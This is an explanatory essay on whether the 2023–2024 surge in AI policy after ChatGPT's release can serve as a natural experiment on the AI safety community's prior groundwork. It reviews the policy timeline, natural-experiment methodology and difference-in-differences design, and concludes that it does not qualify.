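# Was the 2023 AI policy surge a natural experiment on advance preparation?

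## What happened in 2023 and 2024, and what had been prepared?

The 2023 AI policy surge is the rise in government attention to AI that followed the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the policies that resulted up to the end of 2024. Within little more than a year of the release, the US president signed a long executive order on AI, the British government held an international summit on AI safety, and the European Union agreed on a comprehensive AI law.

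How much of this came from people who were already working on AI risk is disputed, mostly among those people. They are usually called the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and advocates concerned with severe risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. Some say most of the policy gains of 2023 would not have happened without the community's efforts. In a 2023 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, one participant credits the new respectability of AI risk to "the 20 years of groundwork the rationality and EA communities have laid down". (EA is effective altruism; both movements overlap heavily with the AI safety community.) Others in the same circles think governments would have acted anyway once they saw what the new models could do.

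In this dispute, groundwork means work on AI risk done before the surge: research, draft proposals, trained people, organisations, contacts, tests and data. If it made a difference in 2023, that is some reason to prepare for the crunch period that many in the community expect. This is the months or few years just before AI becomes transformative, when they think decisions will matter most.

A policy window is a short period when a problem has political attention and new measures can pass. A bill that legislators ignored for years may go through in weeks while the window is open. A counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing, in this case the groundwork, had been absent. Nobody could observe a 2023 in which ChatGPT came out but the AI safety community had never existed, so any claim about the groundwork's effect depends on a guess about what would have happened without it.

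Two errors are easy to make when guessing. The first is to overlook a confounder, something that causes both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so can make one seem to cause the other when it doesn't. Suppose that rapid progress in AI drew people into safety work before 2022 and also frightened ministers in 2023. Safety work and regulation would then have grown together even if safety work did nothing to bring about regulation. The second error is survivorship bias, which means judging from the successes because the failures are harder to see. People remember the proposal that ended up in an executive order and forget the ones that were never adopted.

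### From ChatGPT to the California veto

AI was on governments' agendas before the surge, but it was not a very high priority. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) reviewed G7 documents and found that the group's early statements on AI dwelt mainly on benefits, with some attention to risks. AI was not a central topic at the G7 leaders' summits of 2021 and 2022.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), and TIME reports that it had over a million users within five days. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March 2023.

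The first big public intervention was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. It also called for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, an auditing system, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The letter's page is dated 22 March and shows 31,810 signatures, but the letter probably went public about a week later. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reports that Bengio, the Quebec institute's founder and a leading figure in deep learning, signed on 29 March, and the Effective Altruism Forum's review of the year,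 *2023*, places the letter two weeks after GPT-4's release.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

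Governments had begun to act by then. Early in 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, a unit to study the most capable models. China's regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April, and the final version took effect in August. In May the US president and vice president met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The tone changed as well. *2023* reports that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader of the US Senate, asked guests at one of his AI forums for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe.

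The first American measure was a set of voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the White House announced on 21 July 2023. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the fact sheet in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined on 12 September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. According to *Do AI Companies Make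 Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, and the companies intended to honour them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The order sets out eight principles, ranging from safety and security to workers' rights, privacy and civil rights, and most of its provisions told government departments to write guidance or reports. It also required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government on their training and safety tests. The order defines such a model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a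 serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of these tasks are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Two days later, on 1 November, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Officials from 28 countries attended, including China and the United States, and the countries signed a declaration on the risks of powerful AI and the duties of those who build it. Frontier AI companies described their safety policies, but TIME reports that researchers found many of these policies fell short of the practices the British government had recommended beforehand. Britain's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a state body for testing the most powerful models, and the United States launched its own AI Safety Institute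 that month. The G7 also finished a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that autumn.

The EU AI Act has a longer history than the rest, since the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. Negotiations stalled in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The negotiators announced a deal on 8 December. It classes models trained with more than a set amount of computing power as systemically important and subjects them to extra requirements, including on transparency and cybersecurity. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

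The last big fight of the period was over California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The surge more or less ended with the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, which the US government hosted in San Francisco in November.

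### What became of the measures

Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through Executive Order 14148 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). A further order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The federal government returned to testing in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" get them. The arrangement is voluntary and largely out of public view. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised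 its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September.

The US institute has survived under three names. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates the first change to 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its official page is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and says the centre will serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The newest name was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials were to move there. An Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), said the centre's officials had recently been asked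 to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Britain's institute changed less. After the Paris summit of February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work, though Kraus allows that this could be called largely a rebranding. The Paris summit, a successor to Bletchley, focused on economic opportunity, and neither the United States nor Britain signed its closing statement. The G7's 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety".

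State policy moved in the opposite direction. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law, by the same senator, is lighter and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which has many of the same requirements, in December 2025.

| Measure | Date | Fate by late 2026 |
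|---|---|---|
| US voluntary commitments | 21 July and 12 September 2023 | Never binding; Congress has passed no law to take their place |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025; Order 14409 (June 2026) set up a narrower, voluntary scheme |
| G7 code of conduct | Autumn 2023 | Voluntary; the G7 has since turned to promoting AI use |
| Bletchley summit | 1–2 November 2023 | Led to summits in Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025), the latter mainly about opportunity |
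| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Now the AI Security Institute |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Renamed twice, now CAISSI |
| EU AI Act | Agreed 8 December 2023 | In force since August 2024; the EU has postponed duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (successor) | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
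| New York RAISE Act (successor) | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Apart from the two state successors, the EU AI Act is the only entry here that still puts legal duties on companies. It is also the one a government had drafted before ChatGPT existed.

### What had been prepared

The AI safety community began laying groundwork well before November 2022. Several of the dates below come from participants in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, so they are based partly on memory.

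- Research: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk in 2022, and the pause letter cites both.
- Draft proposals: the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of norms for developing AI that the pause letter quotes in its opening paragraph, date from 2017.
- Trained people: Jason Matheny, who headed the RAND Corporation by the time of the surge, co-chaired the task force behind the US government's AI strategic plan of 2016.
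- Organisations: Matheny also founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, which opened in January 2019 (the discussion has 2018).
- Contacts: the safety researcher Rohin Shah joined DeepMind in 2020, a kind of move that one lab employee in the discussion explains by the chance to advise people making important decisions.
- Tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, appeared in 2020, and by 2022 one participant was using it to guess when Google would start to see AI as a threat to its search business.
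- Data: AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022 about when they expected human-level AI and how badly it might go.
- Public explanation: the journalist Kelsey Piper began writing for the news site Vox in 2018.

People with other concerns had also been preparing. Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 as part of a defence bill. Researchers studying the present-day harms of language models published their best-known paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in March 2021. In October 2022, the White House issued its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers issues such as discrimination and privacy. Executive Order 14110 lists the Blueprint among the steps it builds on.

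It is less clear what the community had ready for politicians and the public. The LessWrong discussion began with someone asking why no plans had been prepared for this moment. One participant who replied, from the Center for AI Safety, had foreseen the surge of interest and moved from technical work to outreach during 2022. Another had expected the subject to go mainstream gradually, and regretted that the community did not have more "huge asks" prepared when it happened all at once.

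## What would make the surge a natural experiment, and does it qualify?

In November 2022, some AI policy topics had years of groundwork behind them and others had hardly any. Over the next few months, politicians became interested in nearly all of them at once. If the prepared topics did better than the unprepared ones, the groundwork might explain the difference. Whether this comparison works as a natural experiment depends mostly on why some topics had groundwork and others didn't.

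### What a natural experiment requires

In a randomised experiment, the researcher uses something like a coin flip to decide who gets a treatment. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment. In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control assign the treatment in a way that is close to random. Dunning, who wrote the first comprehensive guide to natural experiments (2012), required in an earlier article "a credible claim" that the assignment is "as if" random, meaning that whatever decided who got the treatment had nothing to do with how they would have fared anyway.

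Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, describes a very clean case. In some US states, every state senator faces election after officials redraw the districts, and about half of the winners must then serve a short first term so that later elections stay staggered. In one state, officials marked 17 slips of paper with a "2" and 18 with a "4", mixed them in a bowl, and had each of the 35 senators draw one blindly. Every senator had a 17 in 35 chance of a two-year term, regardless of party, talent or appetite for work. Titiunik could therefore compare how often the two groups abstained from votes and how many bills they introduced, and attribute any difference too large to be chance to the length of the term.

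Titiunik would rather call the senators' lottery a randomised experiment run by a third party, and keep the term "natural experiment" for messier cases where nobody draws lots. She sets three conditions for those cases: the researcher neither designed nor carried out the assignment, the researcher doesn't know the exact probabilities, and some outside factor gave every unit (every person, district or topic in the comparison) a real chance of ending up in either group. Even when all three hold, the groups may not be comparable. For example, someone might blow a fan at a stack of application forms and treat the applicants whose forms land on the floor. If the stack is in alphabetical order, forms from the start of the alphabet will fly off first. Surnames are correlated with ethnicity and much else, so the two groups will differ even though chance decided who was treated.

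No one can test as-if randomness directly. In teaching notes on the method, Seawright lists some indirect checks. A researcher can compare the two groups as they were before the treatment (a balance test), look for effects where there shouldn't be any (a placebo test), or find out how the assignment came about.

*When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments* (Sekhon and Titiunik, 2012) describes another problem that matters a lot for 2023. The comparison a researcher wants can be invalid even when the event is truly random. Suppose a random redrawing of boundaries moves some voters from district A to district B. The voters who moved are comparable with those who stayed in A, because chance decided who moved. Randomization doesn't make them comparable with B's existing voters, who weren't part of it and have a different political history. Comparing the newcomers with B's existing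 voters is therefore not a valid way to measure how much being a familiar face helps a politician. Researchers have to check which groups were randomly assigned as well as whether the event was random.

In a case study, by contrast, the researcher follows one episode closely through documents, dates and testimony. This often involves process tracing, which tests a causal claim within the case by looking for evidence that rival explanations would not predict. A case study needs no comparison group, but it rarely yields an estimate of an effect's size. Calling the surge a case study would not be a criticism. *Lines of Demarcation*, an article on method in political science, argues that neither approach is superior, because a natural experiment is only as trustworthy as the historical evidence about how the units got their treatment.

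### Was the shock random?

The treatment that matters here is the groundwork done before the surge. The surge looks like a natural experiment because it was so sudden, but the sudden attention was a shock to everybody in AI policy, so it doesn't settle whether the groundwork was distributed among them as if at random.

OpenAI chose the date of the shock. According to a Reuters story from June 2026, republished by Inside Retail, OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 the company heard rumours that its rival Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and chief executive Sam Altman told staff to release one as quickly as possible, which took two weeks. A New York Times report from February 2023, reprinted as Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, also says executives worried that competitors would upstage them, and adds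 that they wanted user feedback to improve the next model. According to a Forbes passage that Willison (2025) quotes on his technology blog, however, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn in favour of more specialised tools, and returned to it when those failed to catch on inside the company.

So the date was a business decision, but that does not rule out as-if random assignment, which only needs a cause unrelated to the outcome. A rumour about a competitor has almost no connection to the state of draft legislation, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Altman considered whether Washington or Brussels had proposals ready.

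The size of the response seems to have been even less deliberate. Willison (2023) quotes The Atlantic on a betting pool in which OpenAI staff guessed how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, less than a tenth of the real figure. Many employees, some of them in safety roles, didn't notice the launch. The New York Times found that some staff expected a chatbot based on a two-year-old model to bore people, since Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier.

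Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, instead describe the launch as a "carefully staged" media event, engineered to create a spectacle. Their evidence is 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, which are good evidence of how people reacted but weak evidence of what OpenAI intended. The staff accounts are more believable on OpenAI's intentions, but they still call for slight caution because most of the staff were speaking after the success, when being surprised makes for a better story.

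The surge did not surprise everyone. The Center for AI Safety researcher who moved into outreach during 2022 expected a surge of interest because language models' exam scores were rising steadily and because well-connected guests at a party before ChatGPT came out were noticeably more anxious about AI than they used to be. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion had also drawn a lot of attention that year. ChatGPT greatly accelerated a rise in interest that had already begun.

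The accident may explain only the timing of the surge. If Altman had never heard the rumour, OpenAI would probably have released its assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, as planned. On that reading, the surge would still have happened, about three and a half months later.

A worse problem is that the shock hit everyone. The tweets that Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected from the first two months alone came from 117 countries. If every unit gets a treatment, there is no untreated group for comparison, however random the timing was. The shock only allows a comparison of before and after. Titiunik counts a clear line between the two as an advantage of natural experiments, and 30 November 2022 is a fairly clear line. But much more than the usefulness of earlier preparation changed after that date.

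Sekhon and Titiunik's point about the voters applies here too. If OpenAI had picked its release date at random, November would have been comparable with March. That would not have made prepared topics comparable with unprepared ones, because the random choice would not have determined which topics were prepared.

### Was the preparation random?

People prepared where they expected preparation to be useful. The lab employee took an industry job to advise decision-makers, expecting the decisions to be made in industry. Others moved to Washington from around 2015 for much the same reason.

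The gaps in the groundwork were often deliberate as well. Around 2019, a junior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on large-scale risks, expected people working on AI ethics and people working on AI safety to quarrel publicly once AI became a mainstream subject. The researcher proposed ways to head this off, such as having each camp attend the other's conferences, but nobody had time. Senior staff were busy with work they judged more important, such as *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and the researcher still thinks that was the better use of their time.

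This is close to a hypothetical example that Titiunik uses to explain confounding. In the example, a city gives some districts their own local government, and high-crime districts lobby hardest for it because they expect it to help. No district is certain to succeed, so the outcome depends partly on chance. But the districts that succeed were already different from the rest, so a simple comparison between the two groups will be misleading.

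If the AI safety community was good at forecasting, it will have prepared for topics that were about to take off anyway, and the groundwork will look more effective than it was. The bias could also go the other way. Effective altruists deliberately look for neglected problems. If they picked topics that few other people were pushing, those topics might have done worse than average without them, and a simple comparison would then understate the groundwork's effect. Both biases are plausible, and it's hard to say which is bigger.

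The surge would have come closer to a natural experiment if a funder had listed forty policy topics in 2018 and chosen twenty at random to support. The nearest real event may be the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. FTX's founder had supported work on AI risk, and the company failed for reasons unrelated to AI policy. A study could compare groups that lost FTX money with similar groups that had other donors. But this would measure the effect of losing money as the surge began, when most of the groundwork was already done. The scandal also hurt the reputation of the whole community, including people who had received no FTX money.

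### The best available design

Without a lottery, the usual fallback is difference-in-differences. This means comparing the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period. The groups can start from different levels, because only the changes enter the comparison. For the surge, the units could be policy topics or countries, and the equation would be:

Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + β·Prep(i)·Surge(t) + error

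- Y(i,t) is the outcome for topic i at time t, for example a score from 0 to 10 for how much binding policy there is on it.
- a(i) is a fixed level for each topic. It absorbs anything about the topic that stays the same, such as privacy always getting more legislation than the theft of model weights.
- b(t) is a level for each period, common to all topics. It absorbs whatever lifts or lowers every topic equally, including the general excitement about ChatGPT.
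- Prep(i) is 1 if the topic had groundwork before the surge and 0 if it didn't.
- Surge(t) is 0 before 30 November 2022 and 1 afterwards.
- β is the extra rise in prepared topics once the surge begins. This is the number everyone wants.
- The error is everything else that moves a topic's score, such as a scandal or a stubborn committee chair.

Prep and Surge appear only as a product because a(i) and b(t) already account for each of them separately. The product is 1 only for a prepared topic during the surge, so β is the effect of having groundwork ready when attention arrives, not the effect of having it in quiet years.

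Here is an invented example:

| | Before the surge | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared topics (average score) | 2 | 8 | +6 |
| Unprepared topics (average score) | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Difference in the changes (β) | | | 3 |

The prepared topics rose by 6 points and the unprepared ones by 3, so β = 6 − 3 = 3. The calculation assumes that without groundwork the prepared topics would also have risen by 3, from 2 to 5. They reached 8, so the calculation attributes the remaining 3 points to the groundwork.

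The guess relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the treatment both groups would have changed by the same amount. Suppose this is false, and the prepared topics would have risen by 2 points more than the others even without the groundwork, perhaps because they were the topics a chatbot was most likely to make ministers worry about. Then they would have gone from 2 to 7 on their own, and the true effect of the groundwork is 1. The estimate is still 3, and a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the table. If the prepared topics were instead neglected ones that would have risen by 1 point less than the others, the true effect is 4.

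Researchers usually support the assumption by checking whether the two groups followed parallel trends before the treatment. That check is weak here because governments were doing very little about frontier AI before the surge, so most of the relevant topics would score near zero every year. Their trends would look parallel whether or not the topics were equally likely to see more government action later. The assumption that matters is about how the topics would have responded to ChatGPT, which can't be determined from 2021 data.

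Seawright's other checks don't support treating the surge as a natural experiment. A balance test would have to compare the topics as they stood in 2022, when prepared and unprepared topics probably differed in how technical they were, how much journalists liked them and how much money companies had at stake. A placebo test could treat the release of GPT-3 in 2020 as the start of the surge and check whether prepared topics pulled ahead then. A lead would count against the design, but the absence of one might just mean that politicians weren't paying attention. Knowing how topics came to be prepared doesn't help either, because people chose them.

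### Too few cases, and ideas that travel

Even with parallel trends, there wouldn't be much data, because the outcomes of different AI policy topics within one country aren't independent. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order, he cancelled everything in it at once, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of any single proposal. The number of independent cases is therefore closer to the handful of governments that did something substantial than to the dozens of topics one could list.

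Suppose there are six independent cases, three of them prepared, and the prepared ones take the top three places. There are 20 ways to choose three cases out of six, so luck alone would produce this result one time in 20. No result could favor preparation more strongly, yet this one only just reaches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With four cases, two of them prepared, luck would produce a perfect result one time in six. By comparison, the senators' lottery had billions of possible draws. Both the one-in-20 and one-in-six odds also assume that the prepared cases were chosen at random.

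Countries also copy each other. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines 74 opinion pieces on AI from leading Swedish newspapers, published before and after ChatGPT's release. It describes an American debate that had begun to spread to Sweden, and a Swedish parliament that was relatively silent while the EU wrote the law that would apply there. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the best-known voices in the Swedish debate, started the pause letter. Treating Sweden as an unprepared country and comparing it with the United States or the EU would make little sense, because much of its debate came from the United States and its policy came largely from the EU.

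Spreading of this kind biases β, and the direction depends on whether the groundwork helped or hurt the unprepared topics. In the example, the prepared topics gained 6 points and the unprepared ones gained 3, so the estimated effect is 3. The groundwork may have helped the unprepared topics too, for instance if a minister who had read about dangerous models became more willing to regulate deepfakes. If 1 of their 3 points came from this, they would have gained only 2 without the groundwork, so the true effect on the prepared topics is 6 − 2 = 4 and the estimate is too low. But politicians have limited time, and the prepared topics may instead have crowded out the others. If the unprepared topics would otherwise have gained 4 points, the true effect is 6 − 4 = 2 and the estimate is too high. Critics who think that talk of extinction drew attention away from present-day harms are in effect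 claiming that crowding out occurred, and that some of the groundwork's apparent success is a loss for other topics.

### What counts as preparation, and what counts as success?

Estimating the equation requires a value of Prep for every unit, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it. They could count papers, draft bills, trained staff or personal contacts, and each would give a different ranking. For example, the EU's AI Act was already in draft when ChatGPT came out, so the EU was probably the best prepared government in the world if all advance work counts. If only the AI safety community's work counts, it is less clear that the EU was ahead of Britain or the United States. With so few governments in the sample, reclassifying the EU could change the answer completely.

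Publication dates are also an unreliable guide to whether work was done before the surge. One researcher finished a paper on AI risk and held it for months so that it would come out after GPT-4's release and get more attention. That paper was groundwork, but someone counting papers by publication date would record it as a product of the surge.

The outcome is also hard to measure. The simplest approach is to count laws, but even careful trackers disagree on the count. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of its yearly AI Index, counts one AI-related law passed by US states in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 99 in 2024 and 144 in 2025. Stanford's figure for 2024 is about a third higher than MultiState's, presumably because the two define "AI-related" differently.

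Counts of laws also leave out most of what people argue about. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) warns that the number of laws doesn't capture their importance, and that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. It includes only enacted laws, so it counts the EU AI Act as a single law and leaves out Biden's executive order, the company commitments, the Bletchley declaration and the British institute. These are the achievements that the AI safety community most often claims. Someone could instead score each measure by judgement, but a scorer who already believes the groundwork worked may well give higher marks to the policies it's supposed to have produced.

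The score also depends on when one measures it. At the end of 2023 the groundwork seemed to have worked very well. By early 2025 Biden's executive order had been revoked and California's SB 1047 had been vetoed, and by late 2026 both had weaker replacements. In the invented example, suppose that the unprepared topics stay at 4 while the prepared ones stand at 8 at the end of 2023, 5 in early 2025 and 7 in late 2026. β is then 3, 0 and 2 at those dates, even though the groundwork is the same.

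The result can even depend on which level of government one looks at, because federal and state policy can move in different directions. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) describes American federal policy shifting toward deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills.

The scoring date should depend on what the preparation was for. Scoring at the end of 2023 is reasonable if the aim is to get through a crunch period of some months, since a measure that lasts a year may be good enough for that. The later dates are right if the aim is rules that outlast a change of government. The definition of the surge, which ends with 2024, doesn't settle the date, because Trump revoked the executive order 20 days into 2025 and a verdict that changes over so short a gap isn't very robust. Whatever the aim, the researcher should fix the date before looking at the scores.

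### The verdict

The surge does not qualify as a natural experiment on advance preparation. It is closer to a natural experiment on sudden attention, but even for that it allows only a before-and-after comparison.

| Condition | Does it hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had no hand in events | Yes | OpenAI, governments and the AI safety community all acted on their own |
| There is a clear before and after | Mostly | The release has an exact date, but interest was already growing in 2022 |
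| The timing of the shock was unrelated to policy | Mostly | OpenAI was reacting to a rival, though some people saw a surge coming |
| Some units escaped the shock | No | ChatGPT drew attention almost everywhere |
| Preparation was as-if random | No | People prepared where they expected it to matter |
| Trends would have been parallel | Unknown | Scores near zero before 2022 reveal very little |
| There are enough independent cases | No | Only a handful of governments took major steps |
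| Cases did not affect each other | No | Arguments and laws crossed borders |
| Preparation and success have agreed measures | No | The choice of measure or date can reverse the result |

More data would help with some of these problems, but not with the problem that people chose which topics to prepare. Interpreting β requires some idea of how the prepared topics would have done if nobody had prepared them, and that has to come from evidence outside the equation.

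## What would governments have done without the groundwork?

A few governments can serve as rough comparisons. Chinese officials heard much less from the AI safety community than Western officials did. The European Commission drafted its AI law before extinction risk was a respectable topic, and the American and British governments each published an AI policy a few months before turning to extreme risks. Each comparison rules out some guesses, but none is a proper control group, because the governments also differed in ways that had nothing to do with groundwork.

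The guess also depends on what we remove from history. If the AI safety community had never existed, there might have been no ChatGPT in November 2022. Some people in the community think its early members helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started, and OpenAI rushed its chatbot out because of a rumour about Anthropic, most of whose founders came from the same circles. A more useful counterfactual keeps the companies, the models and the release date, and removes only the community's policy work, including its papers, proposals, contacts and people in government. It also keeps the EU's draft law and the research on present-day harms, since other people produced those.

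### Action, timing and content

The groundwork could have changed whether governments acted on AI at all, when they acted, or what their measures contained. People arguing about 2023 often conflate these effects.

Suppose that without the groundwork Britain would still have set up an institute to test AI models, but in 2025 instead of 2023, and the institute would have tested for biased answers instead of help with biological weapons. Then the groundwork did not affect whether Britain acted, but it brought the institute forward by two years and greatly changed what it tested for. Proof that Britain would have founded an institute anyway would refute only the claim that the groundwork caused Britain to act. Similarly, evidence that the groundwork shaped a policy's content does not show that it affected whether or when the government acted. If a clause in Biden's executive order closely resembles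 a think tank's proposal, the think tank probably influenced the clause, but Biden might have signed an order that same week without the proposal.

When an election is near, a delay can determine whether a government acts at all. Biden left office less than fifteen months after signing his executive order on AI. If the groundwork sped up the order by fifteen months, then without the groundwork Biden would have left office before signing it, and Trump, who revoked the actual order on his first day, would not have issued one.

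### Would society have responded by default?

The best-known argument that governments would have acted anyway appeared on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) attacked what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. Many stories in the AI safety community shared this assumption that society would ignore the danger until too late unless the community stepped in. In one scenario from 2022, an AI-made virus kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as it would an oil spill.

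Barnett thought that 2023 had shown this to be wrong. An executive order, a summit, a congressional hearing and a statement on extinction from leading scientists had all come while AI was still fairly harmless. These events followed closely on the new language models, so he concluded that they were prompted mainly by the models, "rather than any special push from EAs". He expected the pattern to continue, because people think ahead and often listen to experts, AI would improve visibly over years, and people naturally don't want AIs to kill everyone. He gave a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He advised the community to worry less about whether regulation happened and more about its quality.

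One commenter replied that the policies "did not 'just happen'", since a huge amount of effort had gone into them, much of it from the wider AI safety community. Another, Siebe Rozendal, suggested that years of writing might have made extreme risks credible, so that when Hinton and Bengio became worried they could read the arguments and speak openly. Ulrik Horn pointed to a ranking of think tanks on AI that placed the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute above Chatham House, a much older and better-known British institute. But Horn had not looked closely at the method, and Rozendal would not give the ranking much weight.

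Barnett's point about dates is good, but it proves less than he wanted. The community had been making its case since at least 2014, and its efforts had led to very little law by November 2022, so groundwork alone was clearly not enough. It may still have mattered a lot once politicians were paying attention. If the executive order needed both ChatGPT and the groundwork, removing either would have prevented it, and ChatGPT isn't the main cause just because it came last.

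The community's surprise is ambiguous too. Barnett quoted one person who put the chance of an American policy this good, as seen from five years earlier, at about 1%. Stefan Schubert, who had argued for years that people underestimate how strongly societies respond to danger, replied that such a forecast must have come from a seriously wrong model. But forecasters could have misjudged how governments behave by default or how much their own side would achieve, and we can't tell which from the 1% figure.

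The two sides couldn't easily settle the question with a bet either. A critic objected that Barnett was predicting what would happen in the real world, where the community carries on lobbying. Barnett answered that predicting a world without intervention had little value, since the community would almost certainly intervene. That's reasonable for someone planning ahead, but his forecast could come true without showing that society responds by default.

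The same critic warned that a Republican president might reverse the executive order and that Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, might lose office. Both had happened by the end of January 2025. ORF (2025), a think tank's survey of AI regulation, reports that members of Congress had introduced over a thousand AI bills without producing a federal policy on regulation. Barnett had expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI improved. American federal policy moved in the opposite direction, though the new state laws fit his forecast better. The 2023 surge therefore seems to show that governments respond quickly to a shock, but it provides much less evidence about whether they keep responding.

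### China

A commenter on Barnett's post proposed China as a test, because worries about extinction were less popular and influential there. If China regulated AI anyway, the community's work could hardly have been necessary for regulation.

China had signed rules on some uses of AI before ChatGPT, though the commenter's dates were slightly off. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that regulators signed rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in an app, on 31 December 2021. They signed rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

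These rules arose from concerns unrelated to extinction. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) follows the rules on recommendation algorithms back to 2017, when the Communist Party worried that the news app Toutiao controlled which stories people read. Face-swap videos drew regulators' attention to deepfakes. In 2020, a magazine article described how delivery companies' algorithms endangered their riders, and within a year public anger had led to clauses protecting workers.

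ChatGPT quickly made the deepfake rules look inadequate. Labels work better on fake videos than on text, and the rules covered only services provided over the internet. On 11 April 2023, just over four months after ChatGPT's release, the regulator published draft rules for generative AI. They required companies to make training data and outputs "true and accurate", avoid discrimination and reflect socialist values. The final version was much less restrictive.

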